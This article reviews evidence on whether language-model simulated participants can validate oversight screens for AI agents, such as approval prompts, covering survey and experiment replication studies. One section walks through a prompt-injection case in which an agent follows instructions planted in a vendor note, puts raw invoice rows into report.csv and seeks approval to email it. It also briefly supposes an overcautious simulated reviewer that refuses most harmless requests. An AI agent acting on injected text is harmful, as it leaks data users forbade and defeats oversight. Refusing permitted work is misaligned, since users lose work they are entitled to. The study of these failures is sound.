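# Can simulated participants validate AI oversight and safety interface designs?

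## What is a simulated participant, and what would it mean to validate an interface with one?

A simulated participant is a language model that researchers prompt or train to respond as a person would in a study. Researchers give the model a description of a person, then a question or a scene, and the model answers as that person might. Social scientists and market researchers use simulated participants in surveys and experiments. Other names for them include silicon participants and AI surrogates.

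Designers of AI agents have begun to use simulated participants. An agent is a language-model system that acts for its user, for example by sending email, editing files or spending money. An oversight interface is any screen through which a person permits, checks, corrects or stops what an agent does. Simulated users offer designers a quick way to try out different content and wording for these screens. For example, the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab used a framework called Janus to evaluate six designs for a permission assistant (*Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*). Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes the Janus evaluation as using simulated users.

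### How researchers make one

Simulating participants requires a persona, a stimulus, a response format and a large number of runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a clear method in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* and used it to turn 15 published studies into 30 tests for language models.

The persona, a description of the simulated person, comes in four versions. The simplest lists sex, age, education and income in labelled fields. In the second, a language model expands those fields into a biography, so that a 34-year-old man becomes Marcus, a warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's soccer team. The third adds Marcus's general attitude to privacy. The fourth tailors him to the particular test by adding that he "accepts app permissions quickly when the app seems useful". If the test is whether people accept app permissions, that description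 already contains part of the answer.

The stimulus is whatever the participant reacts to, usually text. In one test, each simulated participant reads an invitation to a survey, either plain or with a detailed promise of confidentiality, and decides whether to attend. The two versions are otherwise identical, as in a laboratory experiment. Each participant answers once, and the researchers pool the answers for each version and compare the results.

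A screen is harder to present to a model than an invitation. Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, describe how even an ordinary online survey has to be translated for the model. Where a person would drag a slider between two labels, the model gets the labels as text, the permitted range of numbers, and an instruction to return a number in that range. Their platform assembles each prompt from a system instruction, a persona, the survey in a form the model can process, and a specification of the output. It leaves out page layout and the styling of answer choices because, they reason, these change a survey's appearance but not its questions. That is sensible for a survey, but appearance is a good part of what the designer of a warning dialog wants to test.

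Screenshots close some of this gap. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) re-enacted twelve studies of where people click first on a page. The models chose among marked regions of the image because they could not give exact pixel positions. Marking the regions means that someone has already decided which parts of the screen count as possible answers. A model that operates a live web page step by step doesn't have that help.

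A language model's output varies from run to run, and researchers control how much with a parameter called temperature. Li and colleagues set it high to generate varied personas and low to get stable answers. More runs give a steadier average, but only of the model's answers. Li and colleagues left significance tests out of their score comparisons because they could have reached significance at will by running more simulations. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), answers also depend on the persona, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format, so nobody can interpret a simulated answer without considering the configuration that produced it.

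Simulated participants come in three main kinds. A demographic persona represents a type of person rather than a particular individual, so researchers can compare its answers only with group results. A digital twin draws on one real person's earlier answers or interview, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes its task as answering new questions as that person would. Researchers can therefore check the twin's answers against the person's own. The largest public set in common use, Twin-2K-500, is based on 2,058 people's answers to about 500 questions each. One prompt in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and instructs the model to treat the person's data "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

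The third kind operates a browser or an app. It has a persona and a goal, and it clicks, types and scrolls until it finishes or gives up. One example is UXAgent, a framework for testing web designs (Lu and colleagues, 2025). *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers such agents for websites and for desktop and phone apps, and suggests using them to test whether people can find and change their privacy and security settings. Such tests are still rare. Only 18 of the 1,010 ready-made tasks in the MatrAIx library involve using a website or an app, while 621 are surveys and 371 are conversations with a chatbot.

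### The screens at issue

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, following the work as it happened, or reviewing the result afterwards. Common oversight screens fit the same three stages. Before the work begins, a consent dialog lets the user accept or refuse something general, such as access to a mailbox, and a plan review shows the steps the agent intends to take. During the work, a warning alerts the user to a danger, and an approval prompt (or permission prompt) lets the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Afterwards, the user can check an action log. The log in *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, records when each permission was created, when it ended, and which accesses it allowed or blocked.

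Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of 21 production agents. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and that users could not grant it in advance. When agents did not ask the user, they tended to leave the decision to an automatic reviewer that the user had little control over.

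*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how such a prompt can go wrong. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to email report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to use email, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user said not to send.

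The prompt could be designed in two ways. Design A shows only the action, sending report.csv to the auditor, with the options to allow or refuse it. Design B also states the consequence, which is that the agent built this file from raw invoice rows and approval would pass them to the auditor. Prompts like Design A occur in practice. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files involved prompts that gave the command but not its effect. Design B needs an additional trusted component to keep a record of where each file's contents came from, and the consequence it states can only be as accurate as that record.

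### Two approval rates

The obvious way to tell whether design B is better is to measure the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or forbidden actions that a reviewer approves. Its complement, the share refused, is the catch rate. The unsafe approval rate is not enough by itself, because a reviewer can bring it to zero by refusing everything. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless, wanted actions that the reviewer approves. In a study of 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day, Yan similarly counted both the overreaching actions they blocked and the required ones they let the agent complete.

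Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that each reviewer sees ten harmful requests and ten harmless ones.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses design A | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 60% | 90% |
| Uses design B | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 30% | 90% |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
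| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first rate, but the agent can then do nothing. We need both rates to see that design B has helped, because it halves unsafe approvals without blocking any more legitimate work.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not solve this problem because it depends on how many of the requests are harmful. If half are harmful, the reviewer with design B is right 80% of the time and the reviewer who approves everything is right 50% of the time. If only 1% are harmful, the figures are 89.8% and 99%, so the reviewer who approves everything scores higher.

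Simulation is another reason to report the unsafe and legitimate approval rates separately. An overly cautious model might approve 10% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, whichever design it is shown. Its low unsafe approval rate would make both designs look safer than they are, but its legitimate approval rate would show that it also rejects most harmless requests.

### Why designers are tempted

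The most obvious reason to use simulated participants is money. Venkat and colleagues ran 19 experiments on 300 digital twins each, and the 5,700 completed surveys cost $60.49, or about 1.1 cents per survey. Simulated participants also save time. The MatrAIx developers say that recruiting and scheduling people can take weeks, while simulated participants give first results within hours. They add that a team can rerun the same test on the same simulated people after every change to a product. A human panel can't repeat a test this way because people remember the first round.

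Small human samples are also a problem. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, and could not rule out that their two most informative designs did equally well on unsafe approvals. A designer with that result will want a few thousand more participants, and simulated ones are easy to get.

Some tests are hard to run on people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, list what researchers hope simulated participants will allow: access to hard-to-reach groups, studies that would be too ethically risky with people, and questionnaires longer than anyone would sit through, since a model does not tire. Asadi, Appiah and colleagues, in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, call their 128 personas "crash dummies", since a phishing attack can be tested on them without harming anybody. But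 the lack of fatigue may be a drawback when testing approval prompts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners' repeated approvals may come from weariness rather than preference. A participant that never tires would not show this effect, which is one of the things a designer most needs to know about.

### Four claims that a test might support

How closely simulated participants must resemble people depends on what the designer wants to conclude. The four conclusions below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

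A simulated participant can reveal a defect in a design. Suppose a simulated reviewer approves the email under design A and gives as its reason that the auditor is on the approved list. The designer rereads the prompt and sees that it contains nothing about the contents of the file. It hardly matters whether people would reason the same way, because the designer can confirm the fault by inspection. But even if a thousand simulated reviewers have no trouble with a design, people still might.

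*Design B beats design A.* To support this claim, the simulation has to rank the two designs correctly. It can be wrong about how often people approve harmful requests, as long as its errors don't differ enough between the designs to reverse their order.

*Design B lowers unsafe approvals by so many points.* This is a claim about a treatment effect, the difference in outcome that a change causes between otherwise similar groups, and it asks for a good deal more. Write *h* for the unsafe approval rate among people and *e* for the error of the simulation, so that the simulated rate is *h* + *e*. The simulated difference between the designs is then

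(*h*_B + *e*_B) − (*h*_A + *e*_A) = (*h*_B − *h*_A) + (*e*_B − *e*_A).

The first bracket on the right is the true effect and the second is the bias. The bias vanishes only if the simulation errs by the same amount under both designs. Suppose people approve 60% of harmful requests with design A and 30% with design B, as in the table, and simulated reviewers approve 40% and 20%. The simulation ranks the designs correctly but estimates an effect of 20 points instead of 30. The bias can remain even if the errors average to zero. A simulation that is 10 points too high for A and 10 points too low for B would estimate an effect of 50 points. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that even small errors distort an estimated effect if they vary with the thing under study, and that a model's good record on earlier experiments cannot guarantee that its errors won't vary in this way.

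To support the claim *this safeguard works well enough to rely on*, a simulation has to predict the rate of unsafe approvals in actual use, as well as the difference between designs. Suppose simulated reviewers approve 40% of harmful requests with design A and 10% with design B, while real reviewers approve 60% and 30%. The simulation gets the 30-point difference right, but anyone who relied on its 10% figure for B would face three times as many unsafe approvals as expected. If reviewers using B also hold up 10% of harmless requests, then out of 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, they would approve three harmful ones and hold up 99 harmless ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the three would leak or destroy, which approval rates don't measure. The rates may also differ between the test and the workplace. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious,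 and they caution that professional reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

Papers and products use the word "validate" for nearly all of this, and for more basic checks too. ExploraTwin's validation report covers whether the software administered a survey as intended and whether the answers came back in a usable form. On the first run, 99.6% of some 197,000 answers were in range and not blank, but Venkat and colleagues say the report gives no estimate of whether the simulated data are valid. A second use of the word concerns how closely the simulation resembles people. Validating an interface means establishing that it does its job for the people who will depend on it, and only the third and fourth claims amount to that. Finding a defect or picking the better of two drafts is useful design work, but it doesn't validate the interface, because even the better draft may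 let a third of the attacks through. Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers follow up this kind of exploratory work with a human study.

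## Do language models reproduce the answers people give in surveys?

Surveys are an easy test for simulated participants because the questions are already text, each answer is usually one of a few options, and plenty of human answers exist for comparison. Language models do well on some questions and very badly on others, and the results depend a good deal on what counts as a match.

### From backstories to interviews

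Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, trace the use of language models as simulated survey respondents to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, short demographic backstories and had it answer questions from the American National Election Study, a long-running political survey. They called the method "silicon sampling" and found that the model's answers, taken together, followed the pattern of the human answers. They acknowledged that they had compared only groups. Nobody had checked whether a simulated respondent answered like the person behind its backstory.

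Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested whether a language model could reproduce individual people's survey answers. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model then read each interview and answered the survey as that person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) report in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that, in the first version of the work, these digital twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later.

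That 85% is a normalised accuracy. It is the twin's raw accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, because people don't always answer the same way twice. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and two weeks later repeats 80 of her answers. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers and gets 32 wrong, its raw accuracy is 68% and its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

The adjustment is fair, but a high score doesn't require any knowledge of the person. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed a similar score for twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data, and the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency. A simple baseline that predicts the average of everyone else's answers to the question reached 92.6%.

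Park and colleagues have since rewritten their paper around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several kinds of description. The last column below shows each average divided by the 79.5% that people achieved themselves.

| What the model had about the person | Answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
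| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The richest description closes about two-thirds of the gap between a demographic persona and the person's own consistency, but it didn't improve predictions of choices with money at stake. In five economic games, the simulated choices missed the real ones by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of which description the model was given. Predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28. Tests of approval prompts may have the same problem, because pressing "allow" is a choice rather than an opinion. Park and two co-authors cofounded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour.

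### Four levels of match

Simulated answers can match human ones in their average, in their distribution, within subgroups, or person by person. They can match closely in one of these ways and poorly in another. For example, suppose 100 people and 100 simulated participants rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that an AI agent should ask before sending each email.

| Answer | People | Simulated participants |
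|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 30 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The averages are the same, but 60 of the people hold a strong view and only 10 of the simulated participants do. A designer who relied on the simulation would choose a moderate number of prompts and annoy most users, some with too many and others with too few.

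If we split each hundred into equal halves by age, the younger people might average 2.9 and the older ones 3.1, while the simulated halves average 2.5 and 3.5. The overall average is still 3.0, but the simulated age gap is five times as large. Even if the simulation got all of this right, its answers could be matched to the wrong people. Swapping answers within an age group changes neither the distribution nor the age gap, but it destroys any ability to predict what a particular person will say.

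A designer choosing one default setting for everybody needs simulated answers with the right overall distribution. Deciding whether older users need a different dialog requires accurate answers for subgroups, and a system that predicts when its own user would object must be accurate about individuals. Most research does not check accuracy about individuals. Among 52 studies that applied simulated answers, Ahn and colleagues found that 35 checked only averages, 11 checked distributions, and six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions.

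### Accuracy falls away from familiar questions

The polling firm Verasight has run some of the most detailed public comparisons of language models' survey answers with people's. It sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing, but it publishes examples of its prompts for others to inspect.

*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, January 2026) compared survey answers from 2,000 US adults with answers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave for 2,000 personas with the same demographics, party and 2024 vote. Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share choosing an option was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. An error of that size would turn a true 40% into roughly 25% or 55%. The average error was smallest for politics, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care, at 23.4. The model came within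 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, but was off by 33 on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones.

Morris and Leff left select-all-that-apply questions out of these averages because the simulated participants reproduced people's answers to them so poorly. The simulated participants never ticked 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people chose. Permission screens with a checkbox for each kind of data have much the same format.

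By June, Verasight had tried to build the strongest simulation it could. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) drew 1,000 demographic profiles from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each profile's party, ideology, past vote and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every possible answer. Verasight calls the results digital twins, though none is based on one real person's answers. The average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress and 2.1 on approval of President Trump, about as close as a second human poll of the same size would come. The error was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about a US strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained.

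Increasing the number of simulated participants from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Giving the simulated participants current news made most answers worse, because they all converged on the news summary.

A question can also be unfamiliar because hardly anyone has asked it before. In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) used their own survey of 420 Silicon Valley software workers because many of its questions were new. They had five chatbots generate 420 responses each, then dropped DeepSeek because it tended to repeat its answers word for word. The other four produced plausible demographics and party preferences. But 74% of the real developers said they would build a freedom-restricting feature if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30% of the simulated ones. If the same error carried over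 to oversight, simulated reviewers would resist pressure more often than real ones.

The study has weaknesses. The chatbots wrote whole datasets, mostly in batches of 30 to 50 rows, instead of answering as one person at a time. In the exchange they published, Miklian and colleagues also told the chatbot to follow "likely patterns", which invites conventional answers. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how the models judged the influence of chief executives. The study is better evidence of what chatbots assume about developers than of what a carefully built persona can do.

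### Too little variety, too much stereotype

Variance compression is the tendency of simulated participants to differ from one another less than people do. A common measure is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 means equal spread. In the invented email example, the ratio is 0.54. Ahn and colleagues found typical ratios of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three datasets, and 0.99 in a fourth, which holds the GPT-3 answers from Argyle and colleagues.

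Newer models don't necessarily do better. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 0.70 in the tests by Park and colleagues when it was given only demographics, whereas the older GPT-4o had shown little compression. Giving Opus interviews and survey answers raised its ratio to 0.87.

Part of the problem comes from prediction itself. Suppose that 60% of older people and 40% of younger people want a prompt before every email, and that a model gives the most likely answer for each persona. It will answer yes for every older persona and no for every younger one, which removes all disagreement within each group and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 100. Ordinary statistical methods have a similar weakness. When Ku and colleagues predicted the answers of Taiwanese voters, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) had a spread ratio of 0.72, while two of their three language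 models had ratios of 0.84 and 0.85.

A Pew Research Center study found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, results chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Pew has a stake in the question because it relies on human respondents for its own surveys, a policy that Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*.

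Park and colleagues measured stereotyping by checking whether a simulation agreed more with the person it represented or with a simulation given only that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations built from people's short self-descriptions agreed more with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 points, while those built from interviews and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

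Models that follow a persona faithfully can turn it into a caricature. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested whether personas described as high in a trait scored above those described as low. The models that separated the two groups well did so by pushing them to opposite ends of the scale. In one model, the groups were 13.7 standard deviations apart, with no overlap.

A designer can't correct for this by shrinking every group difference, because simulations sometimes make groups look too similar. In Verasight's June test, the simulation moved both parties' answers towards an even split. Its error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, but only 6.6 overall because much of the error cancelled out. Morris and colleagues had asked for probabilities, which avoids the all-or-nothing guess in the email example. They had also estimated party, ideology and past vote with separate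 statistical models, which can produce unusual combinations of these traits. Either choice may have made the parties look more alike.

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* finds the same loss of variety in shopping. The study used the reviews of about 268,000 Amazon customers to build a map on which people with similar tastes lie close together, then placed simulated customers on the same map. Personas based on a real customer's history did well at ranking products, with accuracy between 0.72 and 0.85. Checking the rankings alone would have missed that the personas' tastes were nearly uniform. Similarity within a group ran from 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical tastes, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real customers. Only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real customers had a simulated one close by.

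### Predicting one person's answers

Ku and colleagues tested whether language models could predict individual people's answers, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan conducted after the January 2024 elections. They gave the models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then had them predict the respondent's answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5, got 52.1% exactly right. Always guessing the most common answer got 46.6%, and a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents got 58.3%.

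Given 28 of a person's own answers, the best language model scored 5.5 points higher than a guess that ignores the person. Even that comparison favors the language models, because their prompts included how the population as a whole had answered. However, the models had no complete respondents to learn from, whereas the random forest had hundreds.

*Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) compared 177 people's answers to a questionnaire covering 91 psychological constructs with the answers GPT-4o gave as each of them. One version of the persona had only demographics, and the other added the person's scores on the Big Five personality traits. Adding the scores greatly reduced variance compression, the tendency of simulated answers to vary less than people's answers, but only modestly improved how well the answers distinguished one person from another.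 The simulated answers followed some of the average patterns and reproduced individual differences weakly.

Some of this failure might be unavoidable, because people answer inconsistently. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only the differences between people, and found that language models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of that variation in four datasets. In one dataset, the same people had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation was stable, so most of what the model missed there was stable differences between people.

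Nearly all of the stable part, 54.8 of the 61.2 points, came from people's reactions to particular questions. For example, someone who is relaxed about privacy in general may still refuse to share a location. The other 6.4 points came from some people giving higher answers than others across all questions. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, and the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

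Training a model further on human answers, known as fine-tuning, can bring the spread of its simulated answers closer to the human spread while making their variation less related to the actual people. In one dataset, fine-tuning raised the spread from 63% of the human figure to 93%, but the question-specific variation that the model recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71.

### What predicts a good match

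Topic matters most for averages. Morris and Leff argue that a simulation does well when the model has information about what different groups think and opinion divides predictably along group lines. American party politics meets both conditions. The Taiwanese results also fit this argument. The models averaged 67% accuracy on which party respondents thought would best improve welfare, but only 23% on where respondents stood between independence and unification with China. The independence question's 11-point scale makes an exact match harder, but the random forest still reached 56%, so respondents' other answers did help predict their position.

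Models also reproduce people's answers better when the new question resembles something in the persona or the model's training. Ahn and colleagues compared ten questions about support for policies with 29 others, all of which people had answered twice. People's specific reactions were about equally stable in both sets, yet the model recovered 13.4 points of the variation on the policy questions and 0.4 on the rest. Fine-tuned models showed the same dependence. One explained 7.57% of the differences between people in studies used for its training and 0.73% in studies it had not seen, where a model without the extra training did better.

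Rich data about a person improves the match if it is real and relevant. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of the interview, the match fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% of answers. They found that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and allowed the answer to be inferred for about four in ten. By contrast, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tested detailed customer profiles of the kind marketers write, and found that adding attributes made personas less diverse and did not reliably make them behave more like people.

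Language models are at a disadvantage on questions about overseeing AI agents because they have less polling to draw on. Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, but far fewer on whether people would let an agent email a spreadsheet to an auditor. A twin built from a long interview about someone's work and past permission decisions might do better, but researchers must first recruit and interview that person. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

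## Do they reproduce the effects found in experiments?

A designer who compares two warnings is running an experiment, so the difference in responses between them (the treatment effect) matters more than the average response. A model that gets the average wrong can still get the effect right if it is wrong by the same amount for both warnings. A model may also match people's average response closely but react to a new warning in a way few people would.

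Researchers check this by running an experiment on simulated participants and comparing the effects with those that people showed.

### Seventy survey experiments

In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, some people read a persuasive message, others don't, and everyone then answers the same question. The team gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of a hypothetical American, the message and the question, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They averaged the estimates for each version of the experiment and subtracted one average from another to get a simulated treatment effect. Across 476 treatments, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

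Those figures come from the working paper. The version since published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It still reports a strong correlation, and finds the predictions about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. Some freely downloadable models also did well.

A high correlation means that larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, but the predictions can still be the wrong size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 3 and 5 points and a model predicts 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the real effect. GPT-4's errors were similar, with predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology.

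Bickley also notes that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, though some differences favoured white and Republican samples. Pew, by contrast, found especially large errors for Republicans when digital twins estimated public opinion. The studies used different models and methods, but a simulation could well misjudge what a group thinks and still predict what would influence it.

Survey experiments mostly record what people say they think or would do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a model to predict the outcomes of experiments on behaviour in real settings, and it was right 78% of the time. It was less accurate when the subject was ethnicity, social norms or an ethical dilemma. However, the model predicted each result from information about the study and did not simulate individual participants.

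### Effects that people do not show

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. All were scenario experiments, in which participants imagine a situation and say how they would react. According to a Tsinghua University feature on the project, Li reasoned that these might suit a language model because even human participants need no personal experience of the situation.

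Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects that the original studies found, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when a warning helps new users but not experienced ones. Replication rates were also lower for studies of race, gender and ethics.

More worryingly, when the original studies tested for an effect and found none, the models still produced a statistically significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. Simulated effects were also two to three times as large as human ones.

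Variance compression could account for a good part of this. Cui and colleagues measured the size of an effect relative to the spread of the answers. Suppose a new warning lowers people's trust in a request by half a point on a rating scale, and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The effect is then half a standard deviation. If simulated ratings also fall by half a point but have a standard deviation of only half a point, the same change counts as a whole standard deviation. Less spread also makes a small difference easier to detect, so more results are statistically significant.

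Cui and colleagues suggest that their extra significant results might partly reflect this cleaner data. Some of the original studies may have been too small or too noisy to detect real effects that the simulation picked up. But human studies also report effects that are exaggerated or don't exist. A project described in Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* retested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences on new or independent data. Roughly half held up, and the effects were typically much smaller than the originals. If the studies that Cui and colleagues chose are similar, some of the main effects that the models "reproduced" are not real, and simulated effects exceed the true ones by even more than a factor of two or three.

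Noise in the original studies may also help explain why the two projects' correlations differ so much. Hullman and colleagues give the correlation between predicted and measured effects as roughly 0.85 for the 70 survey experiments and 0.5 for the 156 scenario experiments. Chance variation in the measured effects limits how closely predictions can correlate with them, and the survey experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each, which would reduce that variation.

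### What a simulated win is worth

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for improving an approval prompt. Half would reduce unsafe approvals and half would make no difference. The team doesn't know which are which, so it tests each idea on simulated reviewers and counts a significant improvement as a win.

A team has 100 ideas, and half of them work. If the simulation gives a win to 80% of the ideas that work and 80% of those that don't, the team gets 40 real wins and 40 false ones. Half of the winning ideas work, the same share as in the whole list, so the test hasn't helped the team tell which ideas work.

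In general, a win multiplies the odds that an idea works by

(share of working ideas that win) ÷ (share of useless ideas that win).

If both rates are 80%, the multiplier is 1. The rates Cui and colleagues found varied by model, but any pair of them gives a multiplier between 0.88 (73/83) and 1.19 (81/68). The table applies these limits to the team's 100 ideas. The last row shows an experiment on people that meets the usual targets of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a significant result when there is none.

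| Test | Wins among 50 working ideas | Wins among 50 useless ideas | Share of wins that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates 80% | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Best possible pair (81%, 68%) | 40.5 | 34 | 54% |
| Worst possible pair (73%, 83%) | 36.5 | 41.5 | 47% |
| Conventional human experiment (80%, 5%) | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |

Even with the best pair, a win raises the team's confidence that an idea works only from 50% to 54%. If only 20 of the 100 ideas worked, a win would raise it from 20% to 23%.

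The calculation may be too harsh because it counts every significant result for a useless idea as a win, when some of those results would show the new prompt doing worse. If half did, useless ideas would win only 40% of the time in the first row, and two-thirds of the wins would be real improvements. But an even split seems optimistic, because designers usually test changes that look helpful, and a model that responds to how a change looks will mostly err in its favour.

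The team could also keep only the ideas with the largest simulated effects and ignore statistical significance, which it can reach just by running more simulations. The 70 survey experiments give this approach some support, since larger simulated effects tended to go with larger real ones.

### Newer comparisons

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment fairly close to a test of a safety warning, in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw each headline with a label giving an AI system's assessment, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". The other 278 saw no labels. For each human rating, Hoq and Weninger prompted three models to rate the same headline, giving them the person's political affiliation, any other known traits and any label the person had seen.

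The first column below gives the share of variation in the ratings that the labels accounted for, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The second shows how much more accurate people rated headlines that favoured their own political side than headlines that favoured the other. The third compares the changes that labels caused among simulated participants with the changes among people, for each headline and group.

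| Participants | Variation due to labels | Own-side advantage (points) | Correlation with people's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | about 0 | 0.72 |

All three models showed an overall effect of the labels in the right direction. GPT-5.2's effect was also close to the human one in size, closer than the earlier studies would suggest. Llama's figure was 56 times the human one, perhaps partly because its ratings varied less for other reasons. Gemma's changes correlated with people's about as strongly as GPT-5.2's did, but they were too small. The right correction therefore depends on the model, so a designer can't simply halve every simulated effect. Because the labels did affect people, the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have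 produced an effect where people showed none.

In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier compared simulations with Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology studies on new human participants. Their benchmark therefore did not depend on the original findings being right. Models given personas with demographic and psychological traits agreed with the human replications in 37.5% of studies, compared with 7.7% for models without personas. With personas, agreement was 55.6% for findings that had replicated in humans and 14.3% for findings that had not. These are pilot results from a small set of studies, and the overall percentages would match 6 of 16 studies with personas and 1 of 13 without. Still, the low agreement on findings that had not replicated resembles the false positives that Cui and colleagues saw.

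In a third comparison, human and simulated participants led to opposite design decisions. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied whether an AI writing assistant should learn a user's style from their edits. GPT-4o simulated users who revised summaries of Wikipedia articles for an audience such as young children or busy managers. Two versions of the assistant learned from the edits and one did not. After one summary, the simulated users were already changing less of what the learning versions wrote.

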